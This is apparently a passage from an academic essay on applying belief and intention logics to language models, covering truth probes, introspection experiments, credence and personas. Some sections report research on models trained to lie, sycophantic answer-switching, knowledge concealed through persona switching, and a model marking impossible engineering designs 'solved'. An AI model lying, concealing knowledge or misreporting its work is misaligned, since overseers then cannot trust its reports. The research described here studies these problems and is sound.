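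An answer can contradict what the model represents, though, and probes could in principle detect this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science questions, then asked them again after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. The model sometimes switched to the expert's answer, and probes trained on ordinary true and false sentences were barely better than chance at telling these cases from honest ones. A probe trained on every kind of example did well, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to tell them apart. But steering along the direction shared by all the kinds of truth slightly worsened the model's answers, whereas steering along directions specific to one kind improved them. The shared direction therefore meets Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of uniformity better than their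 condition of use, while the specific directions meet the condition of use better.

The beliefs of models trained to lie are even harder to read. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) built 13 models that say the opposite of what they believe, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models only prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning reached 82 per cent accuracy, partly because the verification had favoured beliefs that appear in that reasoning. Current probes therefore often can't show whether a model that gives contradictory answers also has contradictory beliefs.

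### Closure under implication

Whether the evidence supports K depends on how difficult the inference is. The direction g also separates true from false sentences joined by "and" or "or", though Bao and colleagues found that their probes did better with "and" on several topics. Poulis and colleagues tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Truth became readable only in much later layers, and probes trained on single facts transferred poorly. A network may represent where each city is before it represents the count, or without ever representing the count. If belief requires an encoding of the sentence itself, K fails in any layer that encodes the locations but not the sentence.

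*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested written answers on 350 families of logically related questions. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9 per cent of the original questions right but was consistent across 60.3 per cent of the families. It did worst on contraposition, which turns "if the door is locked, it is shut" into "if the door is not shut, it is not locked". More reasoning raised its consistency to 85.4 per cent, but lowered its score on rewritten "all" and "some" statements from 90 to 70. The older reasoning model o4-mini was consistent across 96.9 per cent of the families.

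These figures fit Alechina and Logan's view that an agent believes a conclusion only once it has drawn it. A model that answers the contrapositive correctly only after reasoning may have had no belief about it beforehand, rather than conflicting beliefs.

### Beliefs about its own beliefs

Axioms 4 and 5 require a network to be right about what it believes and what it doesn't. The closest experiments test whether models notice concepts that researchers add to their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Anthropic's Claude models that researchers might inject a thought, added a vector for a word such as "bread", and asked whether the models noticed anything. A model succeeded only if it reported the injection before mentioning the word and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer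 and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one.

A success rate of 20 per cent falls far short of axiom 4, which allows no exceptions. An injected concept is also not a belief, because a model can represent bread without believing anything about it. Even a perfect score would therefore support only a claim about access to concepts.

A model that nearly always answers "no" will raise few false alarms, so the absence of false alarms is weak support for axiom 5. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced this tendency in the open model Gemma3-27B to features that produce "no" by default, which other features switch off when they detect a disturbance. In one setting the model detected 10.8 per cent of injections with no false alarms. If half the trials contained an injection, its "no" answers would be right only about 53 per cent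 of the time. Removing the direction that makes the model refuse requests raised detection to 63.8 per cent, with 7.3 per cent false alarms, so training had evidently suppressed some of the ability.

In replications too, models detect injections better than they identify them. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models often noticed an anomaly but guessed a common, concrete word such as "apple". This supports "the model believes that something is unusual" much better than "the model believes that it is thinking about bread". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether even correct detection involves a representation of the model's own state, or only sensitivity to irregularity. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), earlier work found that models can't reliably distinguish changes to their activations from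 changes to their input, which favours the view that they are only sensitive to irregularity.

That paper also warns that an injection can push a model towards "yes" regardless of the question. Lindsey found no such shift on unrelated questions. In Gemma3-27B, injecting either of two opposite directions triggered detection for 23.3 per cent of the pairs of concepts the model usually detected. A single direction that promotes "yes" could not explain this, because its opposite should promote "no".

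A model's reports can also understate what it has registered. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's output probabilities showed signs of an injection that the model denied in its sampled answers. A failure of axiom 4 in the text may therefore be another case where the output doesn't match the internal state.

Lindsey's experiment on intention is more relevant to these logics. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally said it was an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that point, Claude tended to accept the word as intended. The judgement therefore depends on earlier activations as well as the text. But Lindsey had created both the word and the apparent intention behind it, so Claude may have falsely believed that it had intended the word. Rao and Georgeff's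 axiom that an agent believes it intends whatever it does intend allows this error, because it doesn't require such beliefs to be true.

### Pursuing what one believes impossible

Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that what it intends is possible. Language models often carry on with impossible tasks. In *Just Do It!?* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago, long before YouTube existed, and scrolled endlessly through the results. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that agents continued with infeasible tasks from the benchmark τ-bench between 25.2 and 99.1 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Neither result violates the axiom unless the agent believed that the task was impossible, and it may never have considered whether it was.

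Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, came closer to testing this. They gave models designs for steel beams and spinning disks, some with loads or speeds beyond the point of collapse. When they asked Claude Opus 5 only whether the load or speed was feasible, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones. When they asked for a full set of answers, it accepted 21 of the same 40 impossible designs and labelled them "solved". In ten of those 21 replies, it also stated that the design was beyond its limit.

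One explanation is that Opus 5 accepted impossible beams to keep the answers that were still valid, because only one of the four quantities requested for a beam depends on the load. If so, it should have accepted more of these beams when more valid answers were at stake, but it rejected 14 of 20 with none at stake and 18 of 20 with three. Not all current models have this problem, since the newer Opus 5.5 rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests.

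The obvious description of the ten replies is

I(solve the problem) ∧ B(the problem has no solution).

But Opus 5 might only have intended to fill in the requested fields, which was possible. Yang and Wang say that their observations concern replies, not beliefs or intentions. The feasibility question was also asked in a separate run, so it can't show what the model represented while writing a full answer. To find out, a researcher could train a probe on feasibility, apply it while the model writes the full answer, and edit the state it reads. If the probe's output was "impossible" and editing the state didn't change the label, the belief would be present but wouldn't affect the choice of label.

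### Four ways to live with contradictions

Suppose some networks have conflicting states. For example, a robot might represent "the door is shut" when it plans a route and "the door is open" when it talks to visitors. A grounded semantics can then change the truth condition for B so that one contradiction no longer makes the network believe everything.

| Repair | B p is true if and only if | Main cost |
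|---|---|---|
| Fragments | p is true in every world compatible with at least one fragment of what the network represents | Somebody has to say what counts as a fragment |
| Impossible worlds | p is true in every accessible world, where some worlds may contain contradictions | The choice of worlds can fit any set of beliefs |
| Explicit list | The encoding map assigns the sentence p itself to the network's state | The network believes nothing it has not encoded |
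| Paraconsistent logic | The network supports p, whether or not it also supports not-p | Some ordinary inferences fail |

Fagin and Halpern proposed the version with fragments in the 1980s, in a logic of local reasoning. The robot believes that the door is shut and believes that it is open, but does not believe "the door is both shut and open", because no single fragment contains both. D and K hold inside each fragment as long as it fits at least one possible world. Both can fail for the robot as a whole, K for instance when "p" and "if p then q" are in different fragments. The philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo similarly describe an agent by the information it can use for each purpose. This description suits a model that judges feasibility correctly only when asked about nothing else. But on one set of 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 3, 10 or 14 depending on how Yang and Wang worded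 the request for answers. If every wording gets its own fragment, the semantics only redescribes the data. It becomes testable if the researcher says in advance which tasks use which fragment.

Without restrictions, impossible worlds are too permissive for a theory of networks. For any list of sentences, there is an impossible world in which exactly those sentences are true. If that is the only accessible world, the network believes only the sentences on the list. Using impossible worlds is then equivalent to listing the network's beliefs explicitly, and one can prove only what follows from restrictions on the worlds. A researcher would have to find those restrictions in the network, for example by showing that whenever it represents a conjunction, it also represents both parts.

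An explicit list of beliefs avoids logical omniscience completely and makes each belief a separate empirical claim. It supports proofs when we know the rules for adding and removing sentences, as Alechina and Logan did for their vacuum cleaner. For a trained network, we would have to discover these rules empirically. The contraposition results suggest that some would hold only most of the time, or only after the network writes out its reasoning, whereas an ordinary proof needs rules that always hold.

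Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025) have already implemented the paraconsistent repair for language models in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*. They ask a model separately whether it can verify a claim and whether it can refute it. Each answer in the resulting pair ⟨u, v⟩ is true, false or undefined. A claim that the model both verifies and refutes is a contradiction, and one that it can neither verify nor refute is a gap. They prove that their method keeps the logic sound and complete, meaning that the reasoner derives only what follows from its premises and can derive everything that does. In a trial on medication safety, with 228 stated and 712 inferred claims, the method found 92 contradictions, such as an inference that opioids are not addictive. These contradictions did not make every other claim derivable.

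Their semantics has no belief operator, but a natural one would make B p true when u is true for p, and B ¬p true when v is. D then fails wherever the model contradicts itself. If "if p then q" means "not-p or q", K survives in a restricted form:

(B p ∧ ¬B ¬p ∧ B(p → q)) → B q.

An engineer could therefore still rely on the inference wherever the model doesn't also reject p. However, the pairs come from the model's answers, so they don't show whether the contradiction is in its internal states or only in its output. Allen and colleagues also store the first verdict on each claim and reuse it, because the model might answer differently next time. The proofs need verdicts that don't change, and here the software around the model keeps them fixed.

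Fragments seem the best choice for a network whose conflicting states control different behaviour, because they preserve the most logic where it is needed. For instance, Cohen and Levesque's theorem about persistent goals sets conditions on what the agent believes about its goal. If the robot's beliefs are fragmented, those conditions need to hold only for the fragment that controls when it stops. The robot could then keep driving until the parcel arrives, even while telling visitors that the parcel has already arrived.

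## Can a probe's score serve as a degree of belief or intention?

A belief operator is either true or false of a network, but most probes produce a number between 0 and 1. This score depends on the probe's training as well as on the network, so a score of 0.8 for "the door is shut" may not be the network's credence, a degree of belief that obeys the laws of probability. Chalmers treats credence as an attitude in its own right, the numerical counterpart of belief.

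### How the training data move the score

A linear probe with a logistic output computes w · a + b from the activations a, then squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b)).

The quantity w · a + b is the log-odds of the score, so it is 0 when the score is 0.5. If the probe fits its training data well, Bayes's rule divides the log-odds into two parts:

w · a + b ≈ ln(frequency of a among true statements / frequency of a among false ones) + ln(share of true statements / share of false ones).

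The first part depends on the network and on which statements the researcher chose. The second depends only on the ratio of true to false statements in the training set. It is ln 1 = 0 when there are equal numbers of each, and ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39, when 80 per cent are true. Retraining the probe on the 80 per cent mix instead of the equal one therefore raises the log-odds of every statement by about 1.39, mainly through a larger b.

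| Score after training on 50% true statements | Score after training on 80% true statements |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 |

The network is the same in both columns. Each probe can also be perfectly calibrated for its own mix of statements, so that 80 per cent of those it scores at 0.8 are true. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) calibrate their probes on separate data but warn that calibration does not show that the scores are the model's credences.

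A moderate score can also reflect the probe's uncertainty rather than the network's. If the network's degree of belief that the door is shut is near 1, but the probe reads a layer where this information is faint, the score might be 0.6. Rankings of scores are safer to use than the scores, since changing the mix of positive and negative examples shifts all the log-odds equally and so preserves their order.

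### Could choices fix the scale?

Economists measure people's credences by paying them for forecasts. Under the Brier score, a person who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 but only 75 from announcing 0.9, and in general people maximize their expected payment by announcing their actual credence. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. This is one of their reasons for looking inside the model instead.

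An agent is easier to test if its training penalized wasted time. Suppose pushing a locked door wastes 10 seconds of the robot's time, while a detour always wastes 4. If c is its credence that the door is unlocked, it expects to lose 10 × (1 − c) seconds by pushing, so it should push when c is above 0.6. If a locked door wastes 40 seconds, it should push only when c is above 0.9.

A researcher could shift the activations along the probe's direction and record the score at which the robot switches from the detour to the push. Suppose the probe trained on the even mix reads 0.6 and 0.9 at the two switching points. The probe trained on the other mix would read 0.86 and 0.97, so the robot's choices would favour the first probe. This would be good evidence that the score is on the right scale and that the robot uses what the probe measures. However, the test assumes that the robot cares only about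 time. A robot that also dislikes pushing would switch at different points even if its credences were the same.

### Calibration without coherence

Credences also have to fit together. The main conditions are:

P(¬p) = 1 − P(p)

P(p) + P(q) − 1 ≤ P(p ∧ q) ≤ the smaller of P(p) and P(q)

P(q | p) = P(p ∧ q) / P(p), when P(p) is above 0.

A calibrated probe's scores can still violate the laws of probability. If half the sentences in a collection are true, a probe that scores every sentence at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on that collection. But it also gives 0.5 to "the door is shut and the door is not shut", which should get 0.

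Models' stated probabilities have a similar problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, which requires

P(p) = P(p | q) P(q) + P(p | ¬q) P(¬q).

Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items, was unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning, and was a sign that the answer was wrong. These judgements were the models' answers, so the credences in their activations could be more or less coherent.

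### The attempt to find beliefs by their consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the negation condition to train a probe without telling it which statements were true. They ran a model on each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the average activation for each answer, so that the probe could not simply detect the word, and then minimized

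(p_yes − (1 − p_no))² + min(p_yes, p_no)².

Here p_yes and p_no are the probe's scores for the two answers. The first term is the negation condition, and the second stops the probe from scoring everything at 0.5. The probe was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, the probe's accuracy stayed above 82 per cent.

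The method can't measure credence. If the network's credence in "yes" is 0.7, the correct scores for "yes" and "no" are 0.7 and 0.3. These satisfy the first term of the loss exactly, but the second term adds a penalty of 0.09, whereas scores of 1 and 0 have no penalty. Training therefore pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. Burns and colleagues connect the second term to the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, but that law is compatible with being unsure which.

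Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found the more basic problem that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can make both terms of the loss 0. This happens when p_yes is 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for those that don't, with p_no the reverse. They demonstrated the problem by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes identified the added word perfectly, while accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes mostly learned her opinion.

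*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed normalizing clusters of activations to keep out such distracting features. This may help with particular distractions, but the proof still applies, so identifying the right feature requires something other than consistency under negation.

### Coherence between pairs of beliefs

Dies and colleagues tested a richer set of conditions on 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their statements were about cities, medicines and the meanings of words, including some about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk. Their probe divides its score between "true", "false" and "neither". A second probe does the same for conditional sentences, "Given x, P". They give such a sentence the truth value of P unless x is false, in which case they count it as neither true nor false.

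For every model and subject, at most 0.21 per cent of the pairs were exactly coherent, but the scores were usually close to a coherent set. The median distance, an average adjustment over nine scores, was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. If all the error in a distance of 0.062 were in one score, that score would be off by 0.19.

The test is also not very demanding. Most of the pairs join unrelated facts, and a probe that ignored x and scored "Given x, P" exactly like P would satisfy three of the four conditions and usually come close to satisfying the fourth. Pairs in which x strongly affects how likely P is would be a much harder test of the network.

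The conditional score also differs from an ordinary conditional probability. On Dies and colleagues' semantics, "Given x, P" can't be true unless P is, so a coherent score for it can never exceed the score for P. But evidence often raises a probability. Hearing a latch, for example, makes it more likely that the door is shut. They acknowledge that their score isn't a standard conditional probability, and they also computed a score closer to one from sentences of the form "x and P". Those results changed when they reversed the order of the two parts, although order shouldn't affect the probability of a conjunction.

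The base-rate problem also affects the comparison. In the collection about cities, true statements outnumber those about invented places by about 1.6 to 1. In the conditional probe's training set, "neither" outnumbers "true" 5 to 2. Unless training corrects for this difference, the odds of "true" against "neither" start about four times lower for the conditional probe, regardless of what the model believes.

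### Turning credence into belief

The simplest way to get a true-or-false operator from credences is a threshold, a rule that philosophers call the Lockean thesis:

B p is true if and only if P(p) ≥ t.

The observers' model of the maze player applied such a rule to credences it inferred from behaviour. For any t above 0.5, axiom D holds, because p and ¬p can't both reach the threshold. Conjunction is the difficulty. Let t be 0.9, and suppose the robot gives a credence of 0.92 to "the door is shut" and 0.92 to "the lamp is on", which are independent. It believes each of them. Its credence in both together is

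0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464,

so it does not believe that the door is shut and the lamp is on.

Axiom K fails in the same example. Let p stand for "the door is shut" and q for "the lamp is on". The implication q → (p ∧ q) is false only if the lamp is on and the door is open, so its probability is 1 − 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.93. The robot therefore believes q and believes q → (p ∧ q), but does not believe p ∧ q.

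The same problem arises at higher thresholds. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing. With a threshold of 0.99, the robot believes that each ticket will lose and also that one will win. A threshold of exactly 1 would restore K, but the robot would then believe nothing, because a logistic score never reaches 1.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

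Hannes Leitgeb, who proved the theorems about inhibition nets, replied that a belief needs a probability that stays high as the agent considers other things it takes to be possible. In a simple version,

B p is true if and only if P(p | x) > 0.5 for every x that the agent does not disbelieve.

The right side of the rule includes disbelief, so the rule constrains all the agent's beliefs together, and more than one set of beliefs may satisfy it. The probabilities for the door and the lamp are as follows.

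| Door | Lamp | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Shut | On | 0.8464 |
| Shut | Off | 0.0736 |
| Open | On | 0.0736 |
| Open | Off | 0.0064 |

The robot may believe that the door is shut and the lamp is on. It then disbelieves every claim that excludes the first row, and learning any other claim cannot lower that row's probability below 0.8464. A more cautious robot may believe only that the door is shut or the lamp is on. It may not believe that the door is shut and believe that the lamp is on without believing both together. The first robot's beliefs match a threshold of 0.8464 and the second's match a threshold of 0.9936, but a threshold of 0.9 is not allowed. Belief is again closed under conjunction because the allowed thresholds now depend partly on the probabilities.

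The drawback is that an agent can lose beliefs by considering more questions. With eight independent claims at 0.92, the probability that all are true is 0.51, so the robot is allowed to believe all eight. With nine, it is 0.47, and the robot is not allowed to believe any of them. A defender can reply that agents rarely consider so many questions at once, but a probe can score thousands of statements, and what a network believes would then depend on which ones the researcher includes.

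Hans Rott argued in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that the theory may be too sceptical for real life. According to Douven and Rott, he calculated the chance that a random set of probabilities would yield any informative beliefs under the theory, and found that the chance was much higher under a similar theory by Lin and Kelly.

Dies and colleagues soften the rule by making stability a matter of degree. The stability of a belief P is the share of other statements x for which the score of "Given x, P" stays above a threshold, counting only statements the model does not disbelieve. They set the threshold at the lowest "true" score among the statements that the probe classifies as true. With three classes, the threshold can be as low as a third, which is a very weak standard for belief.

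Average stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. The score of a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability. An experiment on whether stability affected behaviour paired beliefs with similar scores and had a user challenge the model's answer three times. The model's support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in only 12 of them, and in one of those the more stable belief moved more. Stability therefore seems to provide information that a single score does not, but not much about how a model will respond to pressure. Measured stability also depends on the method, since the scores based on "x and P" were mostly close to 1.

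### A half-open door

A score of 0.5 for "the door is open" could also mean that the door is ajar. In fuzzy logic, such a sentence has a truth value between 0 and 1 that measures how far the door is open, whereas probability measures how sure an agent is of a sentence that is either true or false.

The two kinds of number combine differently. In Łukasiewicz logic, a standard fuzzy logic, the truth value of one form of "and" is

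max(x + y − 1, 0),

so two sentences at 0.92 always combine to 0.84. The probability of a conjunction isn't fixed by the probabilities of its parts. For two claims at 0.92, it can be anything from 0.84 to 0.92, depending on how they are related.

*Graded BDI Models for Agent Architectures*, by Casali, Godo and Sierra, uses both probabilities and degrees of truth but keeps them separate. In its logic, "the door is shut" is either true or false, while "it is probable that the door is shut" is a fuzzy sentence whose truth value is the probability that the door is shut. The laws of probability can then be written as axioms about B. For the door and the lamp, B p & B q has the truth value 0.84, while B(p ∧ q) has the truth value 0.8464, because the first combines the truth values of two fuzzy sentences and the second is the probability that p and q are both true.

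A probe's score might measure how open a door is or how confident the robot is that the door is open. To test which, a researcher could show the robot a sharp picture of a door that is ajar and a blurred picture of one that is either open or shut. If both score 0.5, the probe does not distinguish partial openness from uncertainty. The robot may still distinguish them, for example by taking a second look only at the blurred door.

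### What a degree of intention measures

Casali and colleagues also give intentions a degree. Their agent has separate logics for beliefs, desires and intentions, connected by rules that pass results from one to another. For an agent that gives equal weight to benefit and cost, the degree to which it intends a goal by a certain plan is

r × (d + (1 − c)) / 2.

Here d is how much the agent desires the goal, c is the cost of the plan on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is the probability that the plan achieves the goal. Their example is a travel agent program for someone in Rosario, Argentina, who wants to rest and see new places without going more than 1,000 kilometres. The desire for both together has degree 0.9. The distance limit rules out two destinations and leaves four.

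| Destination | Probability of achieving both (r) | Cost (c) | Degree of intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumbrecita | 1 | 0.67 | 0.615 |
| Villa Gesell | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.317 |
| Carlos Paz | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.178 |
| Mar del Plata | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.105 |

The program adopts the plan with the highest degree of intention, so it is certain to choose Cumbrecita. It also treats the trip's success as certain, yet the degree is only 0.615. Villa Gesell still gets 0.317, although the program has no chance of choosing it. The degree is therefore a kind of expected benefit, not the probability of acting or of succeeding.

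The degree of intention does not obey the laws of probability either. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but the same formula gives 0.565 for going to Cumbrecita to rest, 0.515 for going there to see new places, and 0.615 for doing both. *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, by Casali, Godo and Sierra, presents a later version of the logic, in which adding a second goal may raise the degree of intention if the agent wants that goal or lower it if the agent rejects it.

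However, expected benefit differs from strength of commitment. The program gives a degree to every trip it evaluates, including the three it rejects, while intending, in Bratman's sense, means settling on one. A person may also hold firmly to a plan with modest benefits, or readily drop an excellent one when distracted. The numbers also depend on a scale for desire, and Chalmers notes that degrees of desire, unlike credences, have no obvious absolute scale, so 0.9 means little except in comparison with the agent's other desires.

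The strength of the robot's intention to deliver the parcel would be how much it takes to make it reconsider, which is different from its chance of success. The robot might be almost certain to deliver because it has no alternative, but give up if it came across a charging socket. With a stronger intention, it might ignore every socket on the way even if it had only a 20 per cent chance of getting a stiff door open.

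### Could steering supply a scale?

Researchers can steer a network by adding α times a vector v to its activations. Plotting how often the network acts in a certain way as α increases gives a curve like the dose-response curves used in pharmacology. This curve might show how strongly the network holds an intention, measured by the α needed to overturn it. Maar and colleagues steered their couplets with a multiplier of 1.5, which gives a single point on such a curve.

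Suppose the robot delivers the parcel 90 per cent of the time and otherwise goes to recharge, and that steering towards the socket changes the log-odds of delivery in a straight line:

ln(P(deliver) / P(recharge)) = 2.2 − 0.5α.

Delivery and recharging are then equally likely at α = 4.4. But 2.2 is the log-odds of 90 per cent, so for robots with the same slope, the dose depends only on the probability of acting, which is not what we wanted to measure. The units are also arbitrary, since a vector twice as long would halve the dose. A large dose may also damage the network so badly that it can't act sensibly, and fewer deliveries would then not be evidence about its intentions.

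A better scale would compare the robot before and after it chooses. In the room with two equally good doors, a robot that has not yet chosen takes each door half the time when they are equally far away. Suppose that once it has set off for the left door, it switches half the time only when the right door is 50 centimetres closer, after allowing for the effort of turning. This difference measures how much its earlier choice now counts, and it would be 0 for a robot that decides afresh every second. Researchers could then look for the steering dose that reduces the difference to 0. If the same dose had no effect on a robot that had not yet chosen, the dose would be acting on the commitment and not just on a general preference for one door.

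## Whose belief or intention is it when one network plays many personas?

Suppose a user asks a language model for a scene at the robot's door. A courier is trying to get a parcel through, and a guard is trying to keep the door shut. The courier looks for the key, and the guard hides it. Both plans affect what the model writes, so a researcher searching its activations for intentions might find evidence for

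I_N(the door is open) ∧ I_N(the door is shut),

where N is the network. Rao and Georgeff's axiom D rules this out for any single agent. Yet the scene is coherent, and a novelist could write it without having conflicting intentions about doors. The contradiction disappears if each intention has its own subscript:

I_courier(the door is open) ∧ I_guard(the door is shut).

It would be wrong to treat this as one agent with fragmented beliefs, because the courier and the guard disagree with each other and neither is inconsistent. But it is not obvious that characters in a story can have intentions, or who has them if the characters don't.

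### Four candidates

| Bearer | How it describes the scene |
|---|---|
| The trained network | The network has at most an aim of its own, such as continuing the text well, and has it in every conversation |
| One conversation | An agent that exists only in this conversation is writing a story |
| Each persona | The courier intends the door to be open, and the guard intends it to be shut |
| The default assistant alone | The assistant intends to write the scene, and the other two have intentions only in the story |

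The case for personas starts from how language models learn. People have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate something, and write text. A model is trained only on the text, but it can predict the text better by inferring what the writer believes and wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 short articles. Some of its writers believed one set of statements, some another, and some both, contradictions included. A small network learned to continue the articles without any information about who wrote them. Halfway through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of writer with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average state for one type, it produced that type's statements 89 per cent of the time.

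The network's articles contradicted one another, so it would be odd to credit the network as a whole with a view about the encyclopedia's subjects. Andreas concludes that beliefs belong only to the individual agents a model represents in a context. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly proposed describing chatbots as role-playing, instead of attributing mental states to them directly.

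Developers train a commercial model further so that one character, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call the Assistant, answers by default. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an Anthropic post, they argue that a network learns from human text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. They think it is sensible to discuss the Assistant's beliefs and goals, as one would a fictional character's, even if it is doubtful whether the network's can be discussed in the same way.

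They leave open whether the network also has goals of its own. It might be a neutral simulator, with all goal-directed behaviour coming from the characters. At the other extreme, it might have alien goals and use the Assistant as a mask. Their most instructive example falls between these extremes. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, Bob answers, and he honestly doesn't know. The system reliably conceals the results, but no character intends to conceal anything. Either the network has that intention or nobody does, and a simple switching rule is weak evidence of an intention.

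Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we interact with virtual entities bound to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than with an abstract model or a piece of hardware. He calls these entities quasi-agents, with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a similar answer to the worry that models behave too inconsistently to have goals. If a model writes poetry one day and plays chess the next, there may have been two agents, and the one playing chess has no interest in poetry. They also suggest that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the behaviour in both sessions, which would favour attributing the goal to the network.

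### Finding the persona in the activations

If personas have attitudes, researchers need to tell which persona is active. Marks and colleagues describe work by Chen and colleagues (2025) on persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding such a vector to the activations produces the trait, and prompts, examples and training data can strengthen or weaken the trait. But a trait has no sentence p as its content, so a persona vector can help identify a character without making any particular formula B p or I p true of it.

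Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters. They had three models play 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and answer the same 240 questions under five prompts for each role. They averaged the activations over the responses that were sufficiently in role. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70 per cent of the variation among the resulting vectors. The main dimension was nearly the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end. This suggested a simple measure, the Assistant axis:

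average activation as the assistant − average activation over fully played roles.

Steering along the axis changed who seemed to be speaking. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named its developer. When they steered it away from the assistant persona, it said it was born in São Paulo.

The axis distinguishes the assistant from other personas better than it distinguishes those personas from one another. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon was more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards. A researcher would need other dimensions as well to attribute an intention to the guard rather than the courier.

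### Do truth probes follow the persona?

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the aether, as physicists of Darwin's time believed. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a truth probe then classifies the statement as true. They rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had the model assert such claims, challenged it, and recorded how often it stood by them.

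| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score for the false claims | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer course of character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Narrow harmful data that caused broad misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because its claims are not the beliefs of historical figures. The rise of 0.28 is for statements such as denials of atrocities. The first row is the clearest case of role-play. Those models identified themselves as the historical figure 98 per cent of the time, but the probe hardly moved and the models usually backed down. A fair description is

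B_Darwin(light travels through the aether) ∧ ¬B_N(light travels through the aether).

The longer character training makes this description less comfortable, because it shifted what the network itself represents as true.

Probes can also fail under role-play without tracking the persona's beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed both the character's answer and the default assistant's true answer after the same role-play prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing the prompt. The figures below, for Llama 3.3 70B, are the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one. A figure of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the probe tends to rank false answers higher.

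| What the researchers trained the probe on | Both answers after the role-play prompt | Character privately believes the false answer | True answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
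| Statements plus questions with forced wrong answers | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third column, the prompt describes a character who believes, for example, that 7 × 6 = 13, but who may or may not say so. Here the earlier probes mostly tracked the truth rather than the character's belief. They did far worse when the true answer broke a formatting instruction, such as a request for square brackets. They therefore seem to have learned whether an answer does what the prompt asks, and saying that the Earth is round does not do so when the prompt asks the model to play a flat-earther. The probe in the last row, which von Klinski and colleagues designed to avoid this confusion, shows that the model's default view can still be read while the model speaks as someone else.

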